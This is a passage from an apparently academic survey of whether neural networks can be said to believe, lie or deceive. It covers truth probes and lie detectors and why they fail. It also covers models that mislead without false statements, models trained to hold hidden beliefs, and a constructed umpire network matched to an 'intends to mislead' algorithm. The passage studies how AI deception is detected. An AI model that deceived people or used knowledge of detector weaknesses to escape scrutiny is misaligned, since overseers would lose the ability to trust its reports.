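Geiger and colleagues give the example of a coarse model that adds two numbers after rounding each down to a multiple of ten. For 27 and 35 it gives 50, but the true sum, 62, rounds down to 60. If every pair of final digits is equally likely, the two results differ 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10.

A small error can change a verdict about intention, because the verdict depends only on which of two expected payoffs is larger. If the coarse model gets each payoff right to within ε, the difference between them can be wrong by up to 2ε. In the war game, the honest policy earns 0.1 more than always defending if the target is certain not to attack a weak signaller, and 0.1 less without that guarantee. Errors below 0.05 in each payoff therefore cannot change the verdict.

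A coarse model with a small average error can still change the verdict on intent. Suppose we model the target as never attacking, when in fact it attacks anyone who retreats. This model is right whenever the signaller defends, so it is 95% accurate if only one test in twenty makes the signaller retreat. But it leaves out the attacks that follow a retreat, which are the reason the signaller bluffs. In the model, the honest policy earns 3.0 even without a guarantee against attack, more than the 2.9 from always defending, so the model implies that the signaller does not intend to prevent an attack.

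The score for the tiny network could mislead us in a similar way. With h1 matched to V1, there are 16 combinations of an original input and a second input that supplies the value of h1. The coarse model predicts 15 of them correctly (94%), but a model that always predicted "false" would get 13 right (81%). We therefore need to compare the score with that of a much simpler model and examine each error.

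### Recent work on carrying verdicts across

Beckers and Halpern left open whether actual causation could apply across models, so that an event in a detailed model might cause an event in a coarse one. Putting detailed and coarse variables into a single model to avoid the question breaks the rule about distinct events, because a group's vote total is logically related to the votes it adds up. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) also shows that when some variables are fixed functions of others, generally no causal graph captures exactly which variables are statistically independent. The paper proposes a different mathematical structure that can represent both levels together.

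More recent papers deal with related problems. Xia and Bareinboim show how to translate questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) from a detailed model to a coarse one. These questions include the probability that an outcome would have been different without some event, which is but-for dependence rather than actual causation. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, extend the Halpern-Pearl definition to any model in which counterfactuals are defined, and to causes and effects that involve beliefs. This does not show that the definition's verdicts stay the same when we replace one model with a coarser one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) offers a graded measure of responsibility, which it describes as relative to a model.

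Abstraction may also not preserve enough about interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which Beckers and Halpern's kind of abstraction does not preserve interventional validity, which is roughly whether a model makes correct predictions about real actions. Even if two models agree about their matching interventions, we still have to check which real actions those interventions represent.

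Without a general theorem, a researcher can compare the verdicts directly. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause of an event in a given model. Running it on a detailed model and a coarse one would show which causes appear in both. In tests on random models with two-valued variables, the algorithm was practical for up to 15 variables. That is enough for Suzy and Billy or the umpire network, but a language model would first need a much coarser description, which could change the verdict.

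## Several sets of beliefs that fit the same network

Adding variables to a causal model leaves an agent's functional beliefs unchanged if its decisions stay the same, but describing a decision in finer detail can make a belief appear or disappear. Such a change affects verdicts of lying and deception differently, because a liar believes that what it asserts is false, while a deceiver only has to lack the belief it causes in someone else. To apply either definition to a neural network, we need a standard for what the network believes, and researchers use three main standards.

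### Three standards for belief

Ward and colleagues use functional belief, which depends only on behaviour. It resembles dispositionalism, the view that believing something means being disposed to behave as if it were true. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus as an example of a dispositionalist. But according to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a dispositionalist has to check all of a system's dispositions, whereas functional belief depends only on the decisions in the causal model.

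Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on the rest of the system. On this view, two networks that always produce the same output could have different beliefs. It can also be unclear which part of a system holds the belief. Language agents, for example, are programs that use a language model to choose actions and keep a written record of what has happened to them. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that such an agent's beliefs are the sentences in this record, which may not match what the model's activations represent.

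Interpretationists, such as Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a version by Goldstein and Lederman. In their version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. David Lewis started from the physical facts about a person. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that his approach, unlike Davidson's, allows internal mechanisms to count as evidence.

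### Trading beliefs against goals

An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, and different combinations can explain the same action. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that a coat is available when it is sold out. The customer believes this, and the assistant intends to influence what the customer does.

| What the assistant believes | What it wants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
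| The coat is available | To inform the customer | Honest mistake |
| The coat is sold out | To keep the customer interested | Lie and deception |
| Nothing about the coat | To give a reply the customer likes | Deception without a lie |

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares this problem with the study of animals. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. We are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. In ordinary conversation there is also no clear difference between what a model says and what it does, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believes.

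The problem remains even if we know every choice an agent would make. The table compares the target in the war game with a target that has different beliefs and payoffs.

| | Original target | Alternative target |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the signaller is strong | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Payoff for leaving a strong signaller alone | 1 | 1.8 |
| Payoff for attacking a weak signaller | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected payoff of holding back | 0.9 | 0.9 |
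| Expected payoff of attacking | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If we multiply the probability of a case by some number and divide the payoffs in that case by the same number, the expected payoff of every action stays the same. A scout's report would not help us tell the two targets apart, because it would change the odds by the same factor for both.

Economists can infer people's beliefs by offering them bets. Someone who would rather get a dollar if the signaller is strong than if it is weak presumably thinks the signaller is more likely to be strong. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it.

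Philosophers narrow the options with a principle of charity. Davidson's version assumes that most of the system's beliefs are true, while Lewis's attributes to the system the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. The two can conflict. If developers trained a model entirely on false reports about a war, Lewis's version would imply that the model believes the reports, while Davidson's would count against that interpretation.

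Language models also change their answers when a user rephrases a question. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that these systems have beliefs. They suggest two replies, and the same transcripts fit both. The first is that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, so a model that contradicts itself in two conversations may be sincere in both. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the answers, which would make the contradictions evidence of lying.

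The instability may be smaller than it seems. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes a test in which a model answers many questions about each case, and researchers look for a single degree of belief that predicts all its answers. No such number would fit an incoherent model. In the study, models' stated probabilities were relatively good measures of this hidden number, especially for highly capable models. The test covers a limited set of decision problems, however, and even if a number fits well, it could instead be the model's estimate of what a well-informed person would think, rather than the model's own belief.

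### A signaller with two ways of defending

A constructed variant of the war game shows how functional belief depends on how a decision is described. A signaller can defend in manner A, keeping some soldiers in reserve, or in manner B, putting every soldier on the wall. The target cannot tell A from B. The payoffs are the same as before, except that the signaller loses 0.1 if it uses B when strong or A when weak. It therefore defends in manner A when strong and in manner B when weak, and the target still attacks only signallers who retreat. Suppose also that both armies understand a defence as an assertion of strength.

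In the first model, the signaller decides only whether to defend or retreat, and an equation determines how it defends. As in the original game, the signaller has no functional belief about its strength. In the second model, the signaller chooses between defending in manner A, defending in manner B and retreating. A weak signaller chooses manner B, as it would if it knew it was weak, and would choose manner A if it knew it was strong. It therefore believes that it is weak.

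| When the signaller is weak | Decision is to defend or retreat | Decision includes the manner |
|---|---|---|
| Does it believe it is strong? | No | No |
| Does it believe it is weak? | No | Yes |
| Does it lie? | No | Yes |
| Does it deceive the target? | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on lying changes because a lie requires the signaller to believe that it is not strong. Deception requires only that it does not believe it is strong, which holds in both models. The other conditions also hold in both because the expected payoffs and the target's responses are the same as in the original game.

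The verdict on deception can change if we divide the target's decision into more options. Suppose a target that holds back keeps its guns loaded as a precaution, but would unload them if it knew the signaller was strong. If the model treats holding back with loaded guns and holding back with unloaded guns as separate decisions, the target does not act as if it knew the signaller was strong. It therefore has no functional belief that the signaller is strong, and by the definition nobody has deceived it.

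The same choice arises with language models. Suppose the shop's assistant says "Yes, we have it" when a coat is in stock and "It's available" when the coat is sold out. If we treat the exact wording as the decision, the assistant believes that the coat is sold out, and "It's available" is a lie. If we treat the decision as only whether to claim that the coat is available, the assistant has no belief about the stock.

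The other two standards apply differently to the signaller. An interpretationist would want to explain both the defence and its manner, and so would probably conclude that the signaller believes it is weak. For a representationalist, the entry "weak" in the army's files could be the belief. But the army uses this entry only to choose the manner of defence, so the entry guides behaviour only if the manner counts as part of the behaviour.

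### Early probes for truth

Researchers can look for beliefs in a network's activations instead of relying on its behaviour. One method is to train a probe on activations from sentences that they have labelled true or false. But the labels reflect the researchers' beliefs, which may differ from the network's.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

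(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for giving every sentence a probability of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On average across the models, excluding one that had trained on most of the datasets, probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels 83.7%. They also showed the models wrong answers to earlier questions, to encourage further mistakes. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a probe could find correct answers inside a model even when the model's own answers are wrong.

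*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Probes trained on labelled statements about other subjects correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Training on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53% to 60%.

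The probes trained without labels did no better. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score because the researchers decide afterwards which of the probe's answers means "true". The probe in the last layer had learned to detect the word "not", giving sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated sentences 0.035.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this problem is general. For any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can set p⁺ to h and p⁻ to 1 − h. The two then add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms in the formula are zero and the probe is perfect by this measure. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could compute the feature.

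Their experiments show that training a probe can find the wrong feature. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes were no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and many identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

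In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes predicted her answers about companies, and the others predicted the correct answers. The probes differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Two researchers who ran the same procedure on the same network could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about what it believed.

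### Four conditions for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures with four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly correct about matters on which the network should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, gives the same answer when someone rephrases a sentence, and extends to combinations of sentences.
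- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the network uses it, as we would expect it to use a belief, to decide what to write.

All four criteria come in degrees. Accuracy alone is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where true answers also tend to be easy to check online or accepted by scientists. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a probe for sentences that are both true and widely believed can be as coherent as a probe for truth. The probability that a sentence is both, plus the probability that it is not both, is always 1.

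Uniformity would let researchers apply a probe to questions whose answers they do not know. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic condition because it concerns how useful the representation is to us. Whether a network has a uniform representation of belief also depends partly on the available methods. A network that stores simple judgements in early layers and complicated ones in later layers would fail the condition if we probed only one layer, but could meet it if we had a theory of where to look.

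An example from Levinstein and Herrmann shows why the fourth condition is needed. Someone predicts share prices by reversing the forecasts of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate, and all the information in them comes from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts. A probe could similarly extract accurate information that the network does not use.

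Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing it and seeing what the network does. In a hypothetical example by Herrmann and Levinstein, a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that nobody yet had comprehensive tests of this kind.

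### What newer studies of probes have found

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a probe's position and training data still matter a great deal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at different layers. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on such statements. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 tended to classify true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. An early probe and a later one can therefore disagree about a negated sentence, even though both are excellent on the kind of sentence they were trained on.

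*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes on several question-answering datasets to find directions in activation space along which true and false answers differ. It concludes that these directions are specific to each task, which counts against uniformity, at least for linear probes. This does not rule out a more complicated representation that works across tasks.

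*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion about negation. It proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. If so, their results with LLaMA 30b may not apply to more capable models.

Some kinds of lie seem easier to detect in more capable models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes, one used the probabilities that the models gave to possible next words, and one was a language model that read the models' written reasoning. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

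Cooney also tested 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. The evidence for these beliefs came from the models' written reasoning, and the beliefs carried over to new tasks. The probes and the detector based on probabilities did much worse on these models. Only the detector that read the reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when true and false statements are weighted equally. Cooney warns that this is partly because the selection favoured models whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning. The probes may have failed to detect the beliefs, or may have measured something other than what guides these models' reasoning and behaviour. In either case, Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

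Even a perfect lie detector could miss deception, because a probe that looks for false statements would not flag a misleading statement that is true. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. For example, the shop's assistant might say "That coat is very popular" to suggest that it is still in stock.

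### Whether more experiments would settle it

In science, several theories often fit the evidence, and experiments then rule some out. Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, researchers can see all of a network's activations, change them precisely and restart it with no memory of earlier tests. Burns suggested that only a few features would look like knowledge, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a network predict text from the internet.

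Experiments can rule out candidates even when the list is long. To find out whether a probe detects "Banana" instead of a positive review, researchers can change the word and keep the review. Farquhar and colleagues say that the probe in their second experiment may track Alice's opinion or only whether two words in the prompt match. Expressing her opinion without the word "positive" or "negative" would help to distinguish these two explanations.

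Some candidate sets of beliefs are harder to rule out. A probe for truth and a probe for what scientists accept would give different results only where scientists are wrong, and we usually cannot label those cases. Researchers could train a model on texts about an invented country whose experts make known mistakes. This would distinguish the two probes, but only for that model.

The effect of changing a supposed belief also depends on the network's goals. Suppose researchers change the shop assistant's representation of the coat from "sold out" to "available". An honest assistant would then say the coat is available, but one that wanted to mislead the customer would say it was sold out, and so tell the truth by accident. The researchers would need to vary the assistant's instructions as well, and check that the same change in belief explains its behaviour under all of them.

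This approach works only if the network represents beliefs and goals separately. Suppose a network plays the target in the war game and stores only two expected payoffs, 0.9 for holding back and 0.1 for attacking. These numbers fit both a 90% chance that the opponent is strong, with equal payoffs, and a 50% chance with unequal ones. No experiment on the two numbers could show which probability the network assigns. A representationalist could say that it assigns neither, while an interpretationist could say that both descriptions are equally good. This differs from ordinary scientific uncertainty because there may be no further fact to discover.

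More experiments would not settle the example with two ways of defending either. Both models predict that a signaller will use manner A if it knows it is strong and manner B if it knows it is weak. They differ only in whether the manner is part of the decision. We have good reason to include it when we ask whether the signaller lied, because putting every soldier on the wall is evidence that its commanders knew it was weak. But if we describe every decision as finely as possible and the target kept its guns loaded, the signaller counts as having lied without deceiving anyone, even though its lie prevented the attack.

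## Whether any network can be read as running a deceptive algorithm

Researchers look for beliefs or intentions inside a neural network by matching its activations to the variables of an algorithm, which can be written as a causal model. If there are no limits on the matching, they may be able to match a deceptive algorithm to a network that has no mechanism for deceiving anyone. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about ordinary objects.

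### The rock that implements every automaton

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from each state to the next. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. His argument has three main premises:

1. An object implements an automaton if we can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that it goes through them in the right order.
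2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep changing it slightly.
3. We can match any collection of physical states to one state of the automaton, however little they have in common.

Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock goes through physical states p1, p2, p3 and p4. If A stands for "p1 or p3" and B for "p2 or p4", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, just as the automaton does. The second premise matters because we couldn't match a single physical state to both A and B.

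In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers rejected the first premise. An automaton's rule covers every state it could be in, including states it never reaches. An object therefore implements the automaton only if it would also have followed the rule from states it never reached. Putnam's matching covers only what the rock did, so it gives no reason to think the rock meets this condition.

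Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak, because an object with a clock and a dial could meet it for every automaton without inputs. He therefore proposed automata whose states have several components. Each component must match a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A rock is very unlikely to meet this condition.

Putnam also considered automata with inputs and outputs. A rock usually doesn't produce the right outputs, but he argued that if an object does, it implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. A recent theorem gives a similar result for neural networks.

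### The theorem for networks

A neural network seems much better suited to Chalmers's conditions than a rock, because it has separate neurons and researchers can change one to see what happens. But before matching a network to an algorithm, researchers often apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations. Each coordinate in the new description can depend on every neuron in the layer, so the parts they match to the algorithm may be separate only in that description.

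Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow every possible alignment map, we can match a network to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
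3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same output as the algorithm for every input.

"Match" has the same meaning here as in distributed alignment search, where swapping values between runs must change the output as the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers only replacement values that the network could produce, possibly after earlier replacements.

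The proof goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Only countably many patterns of activations can arise in a layer, but there are uncountably many real numbers. A single real number can therefore serve as a unique label for each pattern. The alignment map writes such a label into every coordinate.
2. Since the network never loses information, a label is enough to work out the value of any variable that the algorithm has computed so far.
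3. Replacing one coordinate creates a combination of labels that need not occur in any ordinary run. When it doesn't, we can choose which activations the new combination stands for. We choose unused ones that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

The spare coordinate stores earlier variables for use in later layers. The map therefore contains the algorithm's output for every possible replacement, and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

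Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, almost certainly satisfies the second assumption before training. However, their proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, which real computers don't have.

### A deceptive umpire made to order

A small constructed network shows what this means for deception. Like the earlier umpire network, it calls a ball "in" if the ball is in or there is a shadow on the line. Its last layer has two neurons. The first, n1, determines the call. The second, n2, assigns a different number to each of the four possible inputs, and nothing later uses it. Without n2, three of the inputs would produce identical activations, and the second assumption would fail.

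| Ball | Shadow | n1 | n2 | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | No | 1 | 1 | In |
| In | Yes | 1 | 2 | In |
| Out | No | 0 | 3 | Out |
| Out | Yes | 1 | 4 | In (false) |

Nothing in this network represents the player or what the player will believe. But we can write an algorithm with a variable M, which we label "intends to mislead". M is 1 if the ball is out and there is a shadow, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm calls the ball "in" if the ball is in or M = 1, so it makes the same four calls as the network.

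To match the algorithm's predictions, we re-describe the layer with two coordinates, y1 and y2, which both equal n2 in an ordinary run. We read M from y1, so M = 1 when y1 = 4. If we keep y2 from input b but take y1 from a different input s, the resulting pair never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can choose which values of n1 and n2 it stands for. We set n2 to 10s + b, a number not yet in use, and n1 to 1 if the algorithm predicts "in" and 0 if it predicts "out". Every swap then has the predicted effect.

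For example, if we replace y1 in the false call (b = 4) with its value from the run where the ball is out and there is no shadow (s = 3), M changes to 0, so the algorithm predicts "out". The pair stands for n1 = 0 and n2 = 34, and the network calls the ball out, as predicted. It would look to an investigator as if switching off the intention to mislead had made the network honest.

A second investigator could use a different algorithm, with a variable that is 1 if the ball looks in, which happens whenever the ball is in or there is a shadow. The algorithm calls the ball "in" whenever this variable is 1. The same matching method works for this algorithm too, and on this reading the false call is an honest mistake.

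| Original run | Run that supplies y1 | Call if y1 carries "intends to mislead" | Call if y1 carries "looks in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, shadow | Out, no shadow | Out | Out |
| Out, no shadow | Out, shadow | In | In |
| Out, no shadow | In, no shadow | Out | In |
| In, no shadow | Out, no shadow | In | Out |

Both investigators get a perfect score, although they predict different calls in the last two rows. They can both be right because their maps turn the same swap into different activations. In the third row, for example, the first investigator sets n1 to 0 and the second sets it to 1.

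If we put no limits on the alignment map, finding a variable labelled "intends to mislead" is not evidence that the network has any mechanism for misleading people. We also chose the label. M is 1 exactly when the network makes a false call, so we could equally have labelled it "mistakes the shadow for the ball". The formal definition of intention also requires a decision, payoffs and reference policies, and the match provides none of these.

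The theorem applies to honest algorithms as well as deceptive ones, so it does not imply that every network is deceptive. The network's behaviour also limits which algorithms can match it. A network that calls every ball correctly cannot match an algorithm that sometimes makes false calls. For a language model, all the matching algorithms must agree on the most likely next token after every possible text. A test that changes only the prompt, such as telling GPT-4 that an ambulance is on its way, therefore gives the same result whichever of these algorithms we prefer. But nobody can check every prompt, and an algorithm that lies only in rare circumstances may agree with a network on all the prompts a researcher has tried.

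### Finding such maps in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of map. The identity map uses the neurons as they are, the linear map rotates or reflects the axes, and the non-linear map is an invertible neural network that they trained. They scored each map by its interchange intervention accuracy on examples held out from training.

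One task, described earlier, was to judge whether two pairs of inputs either both match or both differ. A small network got this right more than 99% of the time. The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the score for an algorithm that first compares each pair fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With the non-linear map, the score was almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference disappeared. The most complex map scored over 80% even for an untrained network with random connections.

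The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In this task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the text named the giver first. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with the non-linear map, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy. The two smaller models also matched it after training, though less accurately than before.

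A model that fails the task can get a perfect score because the score counts only runs with a swap, and the map can supply the right answers for those runs. Without a swap, the model still fails, so the algorithm is not a full abstraction of it. The theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A researcher can detect this problem by checking the model's ordinary outputs, but that would not help with the umpire network, because it makes the same calls as both algorithms.

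The most worrying result comes from networks trained to use a particular algorithm. The task relied on "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" always being equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm computes the two "ands" first, while the other computes "P or R" first. The table gives approximate scores from the second layer.

| Algorithm the researchers trained in | Algorithm they tested for | Linear map | Non-linear map |
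|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands" first | Two "ands" first | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Two "ands" first | "P or R" first | 75% | Almost 100% |
| "P or R" first | "P or R" first | 100% | 100% |
| "P or R" first | Two "ands" first | 65% | 100% |

The linear map distinguished the algorithm the network had learned from the other one, but the non-linear map did not. If one algorithm had been honest and the other deceptive, the non-linear map would have given no reason to choose one over the other.

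The one clear exception was an algorithm that simply copies the first input in the task with two pairs. It scored about 50% with all three maps. The non-linear map reached no more than 55% even on its own training data of 1.28 million examples. When the researchers trained it on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those. They conclude that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in their proof. So in practice, a researcher with limited computing power can't match every algorithm to every network.

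### Several explanations for one small network

Some of this ambiguity also appears in networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained such networks on simple true-or-false functions and listed all the candidates. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

- Several circuits, meaning parts of the network, could each reproduce its behaviour.
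- A single circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the same network.
- A single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

The criteria themselves allow more than one answer. The researchers examined every candidate, so they can't have overlooked one that would have settled the matter.

At least six algorithms can implement the umpire's rule by computing one yes-or-no variable from the ball and the shadow, then making the call from that variable and the ball's position. All six make the same four calls as the network, and the count leaves out algorithms that only swap the variable's 0 and 1. The variable can represent the shadow, whether the ball looks in, whether exactly one of the ball and the shadow is "on", or the supposed intention to mislead. Two of these four options have a second version, whose calls differ from the first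 version's only after an intervention. With a suitable alignment map, all six algorithms match the same two neurons.

### Whether a match explains anything

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of some permitted re-description of the system. They accept that if we permit every re-description, any network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

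They think this minimal notion of implementation is still useful, because we can use a match to control the network. We can change one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the others alone, and the output changes as predicted. But they argue that a claim about implementation can be true without explaining much.

One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs. Its first part, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Its second part, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the circuit outputs it. The circuit never separately computes whether the second pair matches, although we can recover this by checking whether D1 and D2 are equal. To force this recovered variable to "match", we have to make D2 copy D1, which means rewriting a rule instead of setting one number. Many people would deny that the circuit really compares each pair and then compares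 the results. Geiger and colleagues suggest that these people are really judging whether that algorithm is a good explanation of what the circuit does.

They argue that a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and faces. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". If the child failed, we would conclude that the explanation was wrong or too general.

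There is some evidence that this test works. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the map, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect, and the linear map did reasonably well. But testing on new examples of a familiar kind may not be enough, because in the experiment with "and" and "or", the non-linear map's scores for both algorithms were measured on examples not used to train it.

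Geiger and colleagues also say that even multi-layered invertible networks could not learn the maps that exist according to the theorem. This was true for the algorithm that copies the first input, but the same kind of network learned almost perfect maps for several other algorithms. The difficulty of finding a map is therefore only a partial defence.

Their discussion of error bears more directly on deception. A system can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose we explain the umpire network with a simple algorithm that calls the ball "in" if and only if it is in. The network then makes a mistake whenever the ball is out and there is a shadow. An algorithm that includes the effect of the shadow fits every call, so by its standard the network never makes a mistake. To count the false call as an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits the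 network less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction, or may describe an ideal that the system tends towards when something corrects its errors.

Their reply therefore limits the theorem's scope but does not refute it. The theorem still shows that a match alone cannot establish that a network is running a deceptive algorithm in any interesting sense. A researcher could instead ask whether the deceptive reading predicts anything new about the umpire. If the network mistakes shadows for balls, other dark marks on the line should also lead to false calls. If it makes false calls to help one player, it should make fewer of them when they would help the other player. The map we built for four inputs makes neither prediction, because it contains nothing about dark marks or players.

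## Restrictions on which internal variables may count

If we allow every alignment map, we can match a network to any algorithm for its task, deceptive or honest. The variables in such a match are often gerrymandered, meaning defined so that a desired causal claim comes out true. Philosophers and researchers have proposed several restrictions to exclude such variables. Each restriction is well motivated, but each lets in some gerrymandered variables or excludes some genuine ones.

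### Natural properties

The best-known gerrymandered property is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds examined later to be green. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green".

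Goodman answered that we should rely on the words people have long used to make successful predictions. David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others whatever words people use, because things that share them really resemble each other. Either answer would count against the variable labelled "intends to mislead" in the umpire network. The activations that stood for it had nothing in common except that we had chosen them to give the right output, so we can't use them to predict anything about new inputs.

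This restriction is hard to apply to a network because which variables count as natural seems to depend on where the description starts. In the tiny network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1, each neuron mixes the two inputs, and rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates them. The neurons are mixtures when described in terms of the separated inputs, and vice versa. Goodman's answer doesn't help much, since nobody has a long-established vocabulary for the inside of a network.

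### Linear maps

A more precise restriction allows only linear alignment maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Geiger and colleagues explain that neuroscientists often make a similar assumption. If a weighted sum can recover some information, later parts of the system can probably recover it easily too.

Allowing only linear maps can be too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a size. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no linear map gives each position its own coordinate. In 2025 they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly.

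The restriction can also be too lenient, even for a network with only three neurons.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that copies a number x. Its neurons are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2h2 + h3. The network copies x through h3, since nothing later uses h1, and h2 would affect the output if it varied but is always 0.

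Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in part of its activations from a run on 5.

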